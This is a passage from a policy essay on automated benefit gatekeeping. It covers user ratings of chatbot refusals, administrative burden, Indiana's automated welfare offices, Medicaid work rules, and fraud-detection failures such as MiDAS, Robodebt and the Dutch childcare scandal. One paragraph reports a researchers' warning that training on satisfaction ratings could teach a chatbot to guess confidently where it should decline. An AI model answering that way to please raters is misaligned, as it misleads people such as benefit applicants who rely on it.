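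OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition on 29 October 2026 that puts more weight on understanding what people intend when their instructions do not cover a situation. A new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform that understanding, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That context includes what users say about themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges that the order of authority is fundamentally unchanged, so a sympathetic story still cannot override a fixed rule.

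A model often cannot check a claim that its task is only a simulation or a test. The new edition requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if someone describes the task as a simulation, unless it has explicit instructions to the contrary. This caution may prevent real damage if the description is false and does little harm otherwise. Mowshowitz reports that when a request is ambiguous, the model should ask for clarification where needed or offer a safer alternative. Unlike a form that returns only "no", this gives the user a chance to explain, although the explanation may be as hard to check as the original claim.

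Both documents describe intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A user may therefore get a different response from the one the document leads them to expect, and may wrongly attribute the difference to the wording.

### How people rate a refusal

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, measured how people respond to an assistant that declines to answer. In February 2026 they showed 18 general questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, to 599 American adults. Each question came with a prepared reply that was correct, false or a refusal. Participants saw zero, two or four refusals, depending on their group. Some groups saw refusals without a reason, and others were told that the system had found too little information or conflicting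 information.

Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. They rated correct answers highest, false answers second and refusals lowest, even though they recognised that false answers were less accurate than correct ones. The effect of giving a reason for a refusal depended on how often the system refused.

| Refusals among 18 replies | Average satisfaction without a reason | Average satisfaction with a reason |
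|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The improvement was statistically significant only when refusals were rare, and even then explained refusals remained unpopular. Participants rated the system's remaining answers about as accurate as those from a system that never refused. Overall opinions barely differed between the groups, although people with a strong need for definite answers preferred the system that always answered.

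This study measured satisfaction and did not test the fifth step. Participants had nothing at stake and could not rephrase a question, reply to a refusal or say who they were. The reasons they read concerned missing or conflicting information, which they could not have changed by describing themselves differently. Nahar and colleagues recommend that future research examine what people do after a refusal.

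Their findings do point to a risk for organisations that judge a chatbot by its users' ratings. Developers often use such ratings to train language models, and Nahar and colleagues warn that this could teach a model to guess at questions it should decline to answer. A benefits chatbot trained this way might confidently tell the carer that she does not qualify, instead of responding that it does not know how the agency counts her bad weeks. If she believed it, she might never apply.

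## Who is excluded by automated screening

Exclusion means that someone a service exists to help ends up without it because of how the organisation controls access. They may complete the form and be refused, but people can also be excluded without a refusal. Some may give up partway through the form, perhaps at a page that asks for a payslip they have lost. Others may never apply, such as a carer who goes without a payment because a chatbot told her she would not qualify.

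Agencies can count refusals fairly easily, but they may see an abandoned application only as a closed case, and they have no record of people who never applied. A carer who provides a steady 30 hours of care and could also manage a job is not excluded in this sense if she is refused, because the programme is not meant for people in her position. A fall in enrolment therefore supports the sixth step only if researchers can also show who left.

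### Administrative burden

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan's *Administrative Burden* (2018) gives the standard account of why people drop out. It divides the burden of dealing with an agency into three costs. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a programme exists and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, interviews and waiting. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the feeling of being under someone else's power. The carer has to hear about the payment, work out what an ordinary week is, and perhaps describe her relative's incontinence to a stranger.

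Software can shift these burdens as well as reduce them. An upload page saves someone with a scanner and a good internet connection a bus journey, but others have to do work that a clerk used to do. Scott calls the client the agency's "unpaid data-entry clerk", though his article gives no data on how many people this affects.

In their 2010 article "Administrative Exclusion," Evelyn Brodkin and Malay Majmundar used the term for people who go without a benefit because of an agency's practices, rather than because they do not want it or do not qualify. An agency can exclude people this way without changing its eligibility rules, for instance by holding every interview during working hours.

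Some economists have defended application burdens as a useful filter. If applying takes a whole day, people who hardly need the benefit may not bother, and the money goes to those who need it more. But the burden may instead exclude the people who need the benefit more, because illness, poor education and lack of money can make applying much harder.

"Take-Up and Targeting" (2019), by Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo, reports an experiment with 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for SNAP food aid but did not receive it. Within nine months, 6 per cent of those left alone had enrolled, compared with 11 per cent of those who got a letter about the programme and 18 per cent of those who also got help with applying. Lack of information and the difficulty of applying were therefore keeping out eligible people who had never applied. But the people who enrolled after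 getting a letter or help were less needy than those who enrolled without either, which gives some support to the idea that these obstacles screen out those in less need.

### Indiana's automated welfare offices

The best evidence on what happens when an agency removes caseworkers comes from Indiana. In December 2006 the state gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help run SNAP, Medicaid and TANF, a small cash programme for poor families with children. The governor, Mitch Daniels, wanted to cut costs, errors and fraud. Officials thought personal relationships between caseworkers and clients made fraud more likely. In one case, a caseworker had colluded with members of a church to steal $62,000.

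A local caseworker used to guide each family through the whole process. Under the new system, clients applied online or by telephone, and a computerised queue handed out their cases task by task, so they spoke to a different person every time they called. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) reports that call centres left tens of thousands of calls unanswered and that the backlog of unprocessed documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. One missing document was enough for a denial. Staff often treated a mistake as a refusal to cooperate, and the denial notices did not specify the mistake.

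Indiana introduced the system in 59 of its 92 counties between October 2007 and May 2008, then halted the expansion in January 2009. Wu and Meyer used this as a natural experiment, comparing the change in enrolment in the automated counties with the change in the others. They left out the two most populous counties because they were unlike the rest. Suppose enrolment grew from 1,000 to 1,100 in the other counties but fell from 1,000 to 935 in the automated ones. Without automation, the automated counties would presumably have reached 1,100 too, so the estimated loss is 15 per cent. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, as their SNAP enrolment had for the previous 18 years.

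The table shows the losses one year after automation, alongside how often people normally had to prove that they still qualified.

| Programme | Usual time between renewals | Recipients still enrolled after 12 months | Fall in enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | 6 months | 30% | 24% |
| SNAP | 6 to 12 months | 52% | 15% |
| Medicaid | 12 months | 76% | 4% |

Automation reduced new enrolments by a similar proportion in all three programmes. Total enrolment fell by different amounts mainly because people left at different rates, and Wu and Meyer attribute much of that difference to renewals. A family on TANF had to get through the faulty process at least twice a year. The damage to Medicaid was smaller but lasted longer. Four years after Indiana abandoned the system, Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2 per cent lower than it would have been without automation.

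Wu and Meyer also linked the records of nearly three million recipients to tax data to find out who was excluded. The system removed needier people at renewal, those with lower incomes, less education and higher rates of disability, but mostly kept out less needy people at the first application. Wu and Meyer explain this by arguing that burdens deter people at both extremes of need. Those with little need, who are more common among new applicants, decide the benefit isn't worth the trouble, while those in great need, who are more common among existing recipients, cannot manage the paperwork.

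The study does not establish that everyone who left was eligible. Caseworkers in the old system may have kept some ineligible people on the rolls. But the eligibility rules had not changed, and a system that mainly removed ineligible people would probably not have removed the poorer recipients at renewal. Court documents also describe people who probably did qualify. One woman lost her benefits after missing a renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer, even though she had called to explain.

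In Indiana, the state kept the final decision on these cases and call-centre workers did much of the processing, so software did not decide them. The project also combined a new computer system with privatisation and a badly managed launch. Indiana therefore provides strong evidence about the effects of losing a caseworker who knows the client, but weaker evidence about software that works properly.

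### How many of those removed still qualified

Agencies call a termination procedural when a person did not complete the process, whether or not they still qualified. These terminations became common in American Medicaid after 2023. During the pandemic, states kept almost everyone enrolled in return for extra federal money. From April 2023 they could remove people again, and they began rechecking everyone enrolled, which officials called the unwinding.

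More than 25 million people lost Medicaid coverage at renewal and over 56 million kept it, according to *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes* by KFF, a health policy research organisation. KFF found that 69 per cent of those who lost coverage, about 17 million people, lost it for procedural reasons. In its *Medicaid Enrollment and Unwinding Tracker*, KFF gives typical causes, such as an old address or a renewal packet that the person did not understand, and warns that many of these people may still have been eligible.

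But the 17 million may include people who were no longer eligible. Someone who had found a job with health insurance, for example, might have thrown the packet away. KFF's *As Medicaid Unwinding Concludes in Most States* points out that enrolment had also grown so much that, even after the unwinding, it was 10 million above its pre-pandemic level.

One software fault removed eligible people from Medicaid. Children qualify at higher family incomes than adults, so a parent can lose eligibility while the child keeps it. In 2023 federal officials found that many states' systems checked eligibility by family instead of by person. When the records did not confirm that the parent still qualified, the software required a form for the whole family and dropped the child too if the form wasn't returned. States had to restore coverage to nearly half a million people, most of them children.

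Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, studied recipients of SNAP food aid whose renewal interviews fell on different dates in the month. The date is unrelated to eligibility, but households with a late date have less time to reschedule a missed interview. Late dates reduced successful renewals by 22 per cent. Most of the households that failed for this reason soon enrolled again, which suggests that they had been eligible. A quarter stayed off SNAP for more than a year, and the average loss in the following year was $600. The households that failed because of a late date were as needy as the average participant, so the deadline had not filtered out the people who needed help least.

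Burdens can sometimes screen out people with less need and still not be worth having. Unrath, an economist, studied a quarterly report that SNAP recipients had to file, and considers the possibility that it mainly deterred people with higher earnings. Even if it did, he concludes, abolishing the report left society better off, because processing the reports cost more than the better targeting saved.

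### Reporting work in Arkansas

In June 2018 Arkansas began requiring some Medicaid recipients aged 30 to 49 to report 80 hours a month of work or similar activity, a policy unrelated to the state's home-care algorithm. For most of the year they could report only through a website. Anyone who failed to report for three months lost coverage until the following January. More than 18,000 people had lost coverage by the end of 2018, and a federal judge stopped the policy the next spring.

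Benjamin Sommers and colleagues (2019) surveyed about 6,000 low-income people in Arkansas and three comparison states for "Medicaid Work Requirements — Results from the First Year in Arkansas". Among Arkansans aged 30 to 49, the share without insurance rose from 10.5 per cent in 2016 to 14.5 per cent in 2018, and employment did not rise significantly. More than 95 per cent of the people subject to the work requirement seemed to meet it already or to qualify for an exemption, but a third had not heard of it.

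These figures give a rough estimate of how many people the state wrongly removed. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that opposes work requirements, nearly a quarter of the people subject to the rule lost coverage. If fewer than 5 per cent really failed its conditions, they made up at most about a fifth of those losses, even if all of them lost coverage. The rest would have been people the rule was supposed to leave alone. The estimate depends on what people told interviewers about their own work and health, but modest errors could not explain so large a gap.

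### Nebraska and the federal work rule

Congress has since made work reporting a national policy. From 1 January 2027, most adults covered by the Affordable Care Act's expansion of Medicaid will have to show 80 hours a month of work, volunteering or training, at least half-time study, or earnings of $580 a month. The rule applies to about 20 million people in 43 states and Washington, D.C. (Salcedo, *Medicaid's work rule is due January 1*, 2026). Those exempt include parents of children aged 13 or under, pregnant women, and people who are disabled or medically frail. The Congressional Budget Office expects the policy to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034 (reported in Fortune, *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules*, 2026).

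On 13 November 2026 CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, offered states a grace period from the rule's start date until the end of June. KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) explains that states accepting the offer must still check everyone against the rule but need not remove or reject those who fail. States have until 11 December to decide whether to accept.

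In October a federal judge also struck down an extra test that CMS had imposed on medically frail people. Salcedo reports that 19 states and Washington, D.C., have asked for a delay that could last until the end of 2028. Democrats plan to repeal the Medicaid changes when they take control of Congress in January, although the president could veto the repeal, according to NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026).

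Nebraska applied the rule early, to new applicants from May 2026 and to existing recipients from July. The state calls the launch very successful. According to state figures reported by NPR, 86 per cent of affected applicants met the requirement or qualified for an exclusion, and 93 per cent of existing recipients kept their coverage.

Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) reports that at least 1,090 people had lost coverage or failed to get it. Of those who lost it at renewal, 92 per cent had not provided information that the state asked for. Another 4,434 applicants failed to get coverage for "any other reason", a category that Nebraska had not explained.

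The Georgetown researchers, who have long criticised work requirements, conclude that red tape, not a failure to work, removed most of these people. Galewitz (2026) makes the same claim in the headline *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*. This may well be right, given what happened in Arkansas, but the 92 per cent figure does not establish it. A person who neither works nor qualifies for an exemption has little reason to send anything back, and would also be recorded as not having provided information. Somebody would have to contact a sample of these people to find out.

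Nebraska's Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, told Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) that one of his main checks on wrongful terminations would be the number of appeals. That number leaves out anyone who gives up, and a person who could not work out how to send a payslip will probably also struggle to file an appeal.

People can also go without care while they are still covered. Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old in Omaha with kidney cancer, told NPR that a hospital had said he was no longer insured, and that a call-centre worker then told him he had not met the work requirement. He cancelled a scan. The state says his coverage never lapsed and it has no record of his call. Salcedo notes that the number he recalled dialling belonged to an outside call centre for food aid. If both accounts are accurate, two people's mistakes led him to cancel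 the scan, without any decision by the Medicaid agency or its software.

### Whether the gate favours people who will lie

Most of the eligible people in these examples could have kept their benefits by sending a true document on time. The sixth step is the further claim that automated screening that rewards well-chosen answers favours people who are fluent, well advised or willing to lie.

Suppose the carer's programme is meant for 100 particular people. Sixty of them give at least 35 hours of care in an ordinary week. The other 40, like the carer, have unpredictable bad weeks and must overstate their hours to get in. Half of the 40 do so and half refuse. The programme then pays 80 people and excludes 20, all of whom told the truth. Its records show 80 carers with at least 35 hours and 20 who fell short, so every decision appears correct.

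The gate also changes who gets the money. If half of the 100 carers would refuse to lie to get paid, that includes 30 of the 60 who never faced the choice. Those 30 are the only ones who would refuse and are still paid, so carers who would refuse make up 50 per cent of the people the programme is for but only 37.5 per cent of the people it pays.

Some of this selection favours people who get advice rather than people who lie. An adviser might tell 10 of the 20 who refused that the hours they lie awake listening for their relative count as care. If those hours take their total past 35, they can qualify with a true answer, and the number excluded falls to 10. The only difference between the two groups may be that those still excluded had nobody to ask.

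The number excluded also depends on whether software or a clerk asks the question. If people lie less readily to a clerk, perhaps 30 of the 40 would refuse to lie to a clerk who had to apply the same threshold, so 30 would be excluded instead of 20. The software excludes more people than a clerk only if the clerk could have made allowances for the bad weeks.

There is direct evidence for parts of this. Those who dropped out at renewal in Indiana had less education, which suggests that people who struggle with paperwork lose out. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li's "Who Is Screened Out?" (2019) found a similar pattern when the Social Security Administration closed local offices. The number of people receiving disability benefits nearby fell by 16 per cent, and the effect was largest for applicants with little education and moderately severe conditions.

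Some assessors in Seattle also coached homeless clients by telling them what score they needed. The Zurich coin tosses suggest that many people will not lie even to an online form.

None of these studies directly tested whether a real gate shuts out eligible people because they will not lie, so that conclusion is still an inference. A direct test would need to identify people whom a programme is meant for but whose true answers fail its rule, then compare what happens to those who lie and those who do not. The proportions in the example are invented, so the real effect could be large or negligible.

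Misstatement does not always help people get in, either: the Mexican applicants who claimed a toilet they did not have could have disqualified themselves.

Some newer automated gatekeepers favour people whose employers report their wages, who can pass without being fluent or dishonest. Of the 2,449 people in Nebraska who kept Medicaid because of work or a similar activity, 97 per cent met the test through their income, which the state can often confirm from wage data without asking them. Somebody who volunteers for 80 hours, or cleans houses for cash, is more likely to have to prove it.

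### Automation that brings people in

The same ability to match records can remove the form altogether. In an automatic, or *ex parte*, renewal, a state uses data it already holds to confirm that a person still qualifies. KFF's *How Did Medicaid Renewal Outcomes Change During the Unwinding?* reports that the share of successful renewals that were automatic rose from 57 to 68 per cent in the seventh month of the unwinding. One reason was federal pressure on 29 states that had been breaking the rules on automatic renewal. Gonshorowski said that Nebraska could check 74 per cent of people against the work rule without extra paperwork, according to Becker's *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick in*.

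Automatic enrolment can have a large effect because even a small task deters many people. Massachusetts used to choose a plan for some people who qualified for subsidised health insurance but did not pick one themselves. Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner found in "Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?" (2022) that enrolment fell by 33 per cent when the state stopped doing this and people had to take one more step to get covered, and that young, healthy and poorer people were the most likely to drop out.

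Pre-filled forms help too. "The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions" (Eric Bettinger and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment with a US tax-preparation company. The company's software filled in much of the student aid application from a family's tax return, and staff helped with the rest. Three years later, 36 per cent of final-year school pupils whose families got this help had completed two years of college, compared with 28 per cent of those whose families did not. Giving families information about aid without helping with the form made no difference. Because the experiment combined the software with staff help, it cannot show how much the pre-filled answers achieved alone.

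Machines may also spare clients some of the shame of applying. People disclose more to a computer when a subject embarrasses them, and a mother who dreads a clerk's opinion of her may be willing to apply from home. It is less clear how many more people apply as a result. Avraham Ebenstein and Kevin Stange, in "Does Inconvenience Explain Low Take-Up?" (2010), found no increase in the share of eligible people who claimed unemployment benefit when American states let them claim by telephone or internet instead of in person. Perhaps unemployment benefit carries less stigma than welfare, so claiming remotely spared people less shame.

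Matched records could also help the carer's programme reach people who have never heard of it. An agency could find people who receive a disability benefit and write to whoever lives with them. But it would still have no record of how many hours the carer works, so that box on her pre-filled form would be empty.

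## Verification, fraud detection and false accusation

If some carers claim 35 hours of care when they give only 30, the agency has a reason to doubt everyone who claims 35, including those who are telling the truth. It can respond in three ways. It can demand proof, such as a doctor's letter or a fingerprint, before it lets anyone in. It can compare answers with records kept by others, such as an employer's wage reports. Or it can have software score each claim for suspicion, then investigate or suspend the claims with high scores. These countermeasures also harm honest people, which is the second half of the sixth step. How many they harm, and how badly, depends on the method and on what the agency does when an answer fails the check.

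### What fraud costs

Agencies have good reasons to check claims. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) cites an estimate by the Government Accountability Office, the US federal auditor, that fraud accounted for $100 billion to $135 billion of unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 per cent of the total. Criminal groups committed most of the fraud, using stolen identities and bots that filed claims in several states.

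The California State Auditor (2021) reported that the state's unemployment agency had, by its own estimate, paid $810 million on claims in prisoners' names because it did not regularly compare claims with prison records. The auditor also found more than 1,700 claims that gave the same address. Simple comparisons would have caught many of these claims without most honest claimants having to do anything extra.

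Gilman, a law professor who directs a legal clinic, accepts that agencies must fight this kind of fraud but argues that they mostly look for it among the wrong people. An agency that treats its whole error rate as fraud will greatly overestimate how many clients lie. SNAP overpaid by 6.18 per cent in 2019, but the department that runs it warns that overpayments are not the same as fraud, and most come from mistakes by recipients, staff or programmers. Medicaid makes about $31 billion a year in improper payments, almost 80 per cent of which reflect insufficient documentation. Before the pandemic, fraud accounted for about a quarter of unemployment overpayments.

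### Proof before entry

In 1995 New York City began taking welfare applicants' fingerprints to find people who claimed twice. It found 43 among 148,000 recipients. A $9.6 million fingerprinting scheme in Los Angeles County found two cases of intentional fraud in its first four months. These numbers, which Gilman cites, don't count people who may have dropped a second claim when they heard about the scanners, so they don't prove that the checks were useless. Measuring this deterrent effect requires comparing places with and without the checks.

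Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, made such a comparison in India's largest social protection programme, which provides subsidised food. People in the supply chain were diverting some of the food before it reached recipients. The state of Jharkhand began requiring recipients to confirm their identity biometrically, usually with a fingerprint, when they collected their rations. It introduced the requirement earlier in randomly chosen areas.

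The requirement made recipients prove who they were to stop theft that was mostly by other people. In a 2020 version of the study, it did not reduce corruption by itself, and people who had not previously registered an identity number received 10 per cent less food. Corruption fell sharply only when the state started using the shops' electronic records to decide how much grain to send them, but recipients then got less too. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms.

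A fingerprint would not settle the carer's case, because it would verify her identity but not her hours. American Medicaid has tried to verify hours of home care with compulsory phone apps that record where care workers are and when. Alexandra Mateescu, whose study Gilman cites, found that small slips in using the apps often delayed or reduced workers' wages. The carer might fare even worse, because if she lives with her relative, an app would show that she was at home all week but not whether she spent the night lifting someone or sleeping.

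### Records that somebody else keeps

A record from a third party can make lying almost impossible. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and left the other half unaudited. The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayers reported.

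The same people often have both kinds of income, so a difference in character cannot easily explain the result. An employee who understates her salary contradicts a figure the authority already has, and she would need her employer's help to change that figure. Similarly, a record that made detection certain would turn the carer's gain of 50 from overstating into a loss of 150, if being caught meant losing the payment of 100 and paying a fine of another 100. This would remove her financial incentive to overstate without requiring her to become more honest or the agency to ask her for a document.

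The following year the Danish authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers in both halves. The letters and the earlier audits raised the income that people reported themselves but had no effect on income that third parties reported, where there was almost no underreporting to find.

Automated checks depend on the record being right and belonging to the right person. In 2018 the US Social Security Administration began using Accurint, a commercial database, to look for undeclared property owned by recipients of a benefit for poor elderly and disabled people. Accurint matched people by first and last name alone. According to a government audit that Gilman cites, 7 per cent of the search results were false matches, while only 4.6 per cent were accurate matches that affected someone's eligibility. False matches were more likely for people with common surnames, and a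 quarter of Hispanic Americans share just 26 surnames.

When a client says she owns no house but a database lists her as an owner, either could be wrong. If the agency considers only the possibility that the client is wrong, an error in the record becomes evidence that she lied, and she has to get it corrected. She may not know which database the agency used, and it is hard to prove that one does not own a house. Software in India wrongly recorded several thousand living people as dead, and officials often trusted the software over claimants' evidence to the contrary.

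### Scores and the base rate

A suspicion score is a prediction from patterns in other people's cases, so it can be wrong about a client even when every record is correct. How often a flag is wrong depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common false claims are.

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 2 per cent are false. Its software flags 90 per cent of the false claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It therefore flags 180 of the 200 false claims and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones. Of the 670 claims it flags, 73 per cent are honest. The table shows the same software's results at other base rates.

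| Share of the 10,000 claims that are false | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

A vendor could test this software on a sample in which one claim in five was false and truthfully advertise that 82 per cent of its flags were correct. If an agency with 2 per cent false claims then bought the software, most of the flags it received would be wrong.

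The 490 wrong flags take up staff time and perhaps cause a short delay if an official investigates each flag before anything happens to the client. If the software stops payments automatically, 490 honest people lose their money so that the agency can catch 180 others. Running a second, equally accurate test on the flagged claims would leave about 162 false claims and 25 honest ones flagged, so 87 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. If both rely on the same faulty wage record, the second will repeat the error.

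Early in the pandemic, a Thomson Reuters product called Fraud Detect flagged 1.1 million of ten million unemployment claims in California, and the state suspended benefits on all the flagged claims. It later cleared more than 600,000 of them, according to a complaint by a privacy group that Gilman cites. At most 46 per cent of the flags were therefore right, and the true share could be much lower, because the claims the state did not clear were not necessarily fraudulent.

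Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* reported that of 1.1 million people whom the state told to verify their identity, about 409,000 had done so by February 2021, 454,000 had never opened the email, and 71,000 had given up or could not complete the check. Criminals using stolen names would ignore the email, but so might honest workers who took it for a scam. The state auditor found that the agency did not measure how well any of its fraud tools worked, so it could not know which ones merely delayed legitimate claimants.

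A score can also be no better than chance. From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam scored about 30,000 benefit recipients on 315 facts, including the length of their last relationship and social workers' opinions of their appearance. Journalists who obtained the code found that honest mistakes counted as signs of fraud in the algorithm's training data, and that people who struggled with Dutch were twice as likely as fluent speakers to be flagged. The city's own evaluation found that the algorithm did no better than picking people at random. If the software in the example were that poor, 98 per cent of its flags would be wrong.

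### Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands

In 2013 Michigan introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to run its unemployment insurance. According to *More than a digital system* (Giest and Klievink, 2022), the unemployment agency let go roughly a third of the staff who dealt directly with the public. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between what claimants had reported and other data. It had only quarterly totals for earnings, so it spread each total evenly over the weeks of the quarter.

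A worker might earn $1,300 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lose her job and truthfully report no earnings for the other seven. Her $7,800 averages $600 a week over the quarter. MiDAS would compare each of her seven reports of zero earnings with that $600 average and find seven discrepancies.

MiDAS then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for an answer. It searched up to six years back, so many of these claimants had stopped claiming long before and had no reason to log in. The agency did not email, write or telephone to tell them about the questionnaire. If they did not respond, MiDAS automatically found them guilty of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, nobody at the agency considered whether a discrepancy was deliberate. The state accused more than 40,000 people and demanded up to four times the original benefits,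 plus interest.

A later review of more than 22,000 of these findings concluded that 93 per cent did not involve fraud. One judge wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". Michigan stopped the automatic findings in 2015 and later refunded some of the money. A 2017 law requires a person to take part in such findings.

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same arithmetical mistake over a longer period. From 2016 it compared benefit payments with tax returns, dividing each person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights. People who had worked irregularly or for only part of the year could appear to have hidden earnings while claiming. Officials had previously reviewed such discrepancies, but the scheme sent debt notices without human scrutiny, and people had to repay the money or prove they did not owe it. Some clicked a "next" button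 on the website without realising this counted as an admission.

More than 526,000 people received notices. A demand for repayment is not formally an accusation of fraud, but the royal commission that investigated the scheme concluded that it "made many people feel like criminals". It also found that actual welfare fraud made up less than 0.1 per cent of cases. The government ended the scheme in November 2019 after a court challenge and agreed to refund more than 380,000 people. The scheme was supposed to save billions but had a net cost of A$2.37 billion.

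Unemployment benefits depend on what a person earned in particular weeks, which an average doesn't show. An average can be the right measure in other cases, and it might help the carer, whose bad weeks would raise her figure.

In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, officials trusted a scoring system that associated low income and foreign nationality with a higher risk of fraud. The tax authority, which pays the benefit, used the system from 2013. Officials expected parents to prove their innocence without telling them why they were under suspicion or which documents were missing. For years the authority also read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, so a gap in the paperwork could leave them thousands of euros in debt.

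The Dutch tax authority accused as many as 30,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and in 94 per cent of cases the government could not produce evidence of wrongful intent. More than 1,600 children from the affected families went into foster care, although the accusations may not explain every placement. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Keeping officials in the process did not protect the parents, perhaps because the officials believed the base rate of fraud was high. A parliamentary investigation criticised the assumption that 80 per cent of recipients were fraudsters. If that assumption had been correct, the software in the earlier example would have been right about 99 per cent of the people it flagged, and an official would have had little reason to question its flags.

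### Telephone claims to Social Security

The Social Security Administration found that 40 per cent of bank-detail fraud involved a phone call, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025). In March 2025 an engineer from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, misreported this on Fox News, saying that 40 per cent of calls to the agency to change bank details came from fraudsters. The two percentages can be very different. If criminals made 400 fraudulent changes by phone and 600 by other means, 40 per cent of the fraud would involve a call. But if the agency received a million calls to change bank details, only 0.04 per cent of them would be fraudulent.

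The agency first announced that people could no longer claim benefits by phone, then retreated and said it would run an anti-fraud check on every telephone claim from 14 April. It expected the check might flag 70,000 of 4.5 million claims a year, according to The Signal's *Social Security set to improve phone claim processing* (2025). People under suspicion would have to prove their identity at an office.

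By May the agency had checked more than 110,000 claims. According to an internal document obtained by Nextgov/FCW, fewer than 1 per cent had raised any suspicion and two were probably fraudulent. Some criminals may have stopped phoning once they heard about the check, so these figures do not measure how much fraud there was before. To run the check, the agency held phone claims for retirement, survivors' and family benefits for three days, but it exempted disability claims after its own staff objected. The agency soon dropped the hold, which had slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25 per cent and delayed honest people's claims along with suspicious ones.

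The SSA's defence concerned a different kind of fraud. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that checks on changes to bank details had flagged over 20,000 Social Security numbers in four weeks and saved an estimated $19.9 million (*SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud*, 2025). Up to 72 per cent of the people involved did not try again, which the spokesperson called a strong sign that many attempts were not legitimate.

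That is possible, but the figure fits other explanations. If half of the 20,000 were criminals and all of them gave up, the total would reach 72 per cent only if 44 per cent of the honest half also gave up. Honest people had reasons to give up, since the alternatives were an online code or a trip to an office. The estimate of savings also depends on how many of these people were criminals.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, drew the opposite inference, saying on a podcast that the way to find a fraudster is to stop payments, because "whoever screams is the one stealing" (Fortune, 2025). If both silence and complaint suggest guilt, an honest person whose payment stops cannot appear innocent.

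### What American law requires

Fraud in American benefit programmes generally means a knowing and deliberate false statement or omission. A mismatch between two records can show that one of them is wrong, but not what the client knew. In 2023 a federal appeals court made this point about MiDAS, saying that it "does not make sense to empower a computer program to make fraud findings" that depend on a claimant's intent.

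The same court nevertheless dismissed the claims against Michigan's officials, holding that they had not violated clearly established rights. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) requires notice and a hearing before an agency ends someone's welfare benefits, but the court reasoned that the findings concerned collecting past payments, not ending current benefits. A person's right to a hearing can therefore be clearer before the state ends current benefits than before it demands repayment of several years' worth.

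Gilman identifies other gaps. The constitution restrains a private company only when its actions count as the state's. A lower court found that MiDAS's contractors had worked closely enough with Michigan for the constitution to apply, but the contractors settled before the court ruled on their liability. A company that sells a finished product to an agency and has little further contact with it would be harder to sue. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people a right to dispute errors in reports about them, but vendors of fraud software say it does not cover their products. State privacy laws generally exempt government agencies.

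Discrimination is also hard to challenge in the United States. The constitution forbids only intentional discrimination by government, and private lawsuits under the main civil-rights law for federally funded programmes must also prove intent, but a score can disadvantage people even if its designer never meant it to. Gilman found no American court decision on a welfare algorithm under discrimination law. Dutch law reaches further. The data protection regulator found the use of nationality in the childcare system discriminatory, and in 2020 a court struck down SyRI, another fraud-detection system, partly because it could unintentionally disadvantage immigrants and poorer people.

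Gilman wants agencies to test such software before they use it, publish data on how it performs and keep people in charge of the decisions. Testing would deal most directly with the base-rate problem. An agency could run a new score for several months without acting on it, investigate a random sample of flagged and unflagged claims, and estimate how many honest people it would have accused.

### Whether suspicion breeds concealment

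In the Danish experiment, taxpayers who had been audited or had received a threatening letter declared more of the income that only they could report. This counts against the simplest version of a feedback loop that critics of fraud detection sometimes describe, in which suspicion makes clients hide more and the agency then becomes more suspicious.

Other evidence suggests that people hide things for reasons that have little to do with suspicion. Kaaryn Gustafson, whose research Gilman cites, found, as Edin and Lein had, that some mothers on welfare hid small earnings because their families could not live on the benefit. A study of fraud convictions in California found that most involved about $164 a month per member of the household. Checks may only redirect this kind of concealment, as they seem to have done among the mothers Gilliom interviewed in Ohio.

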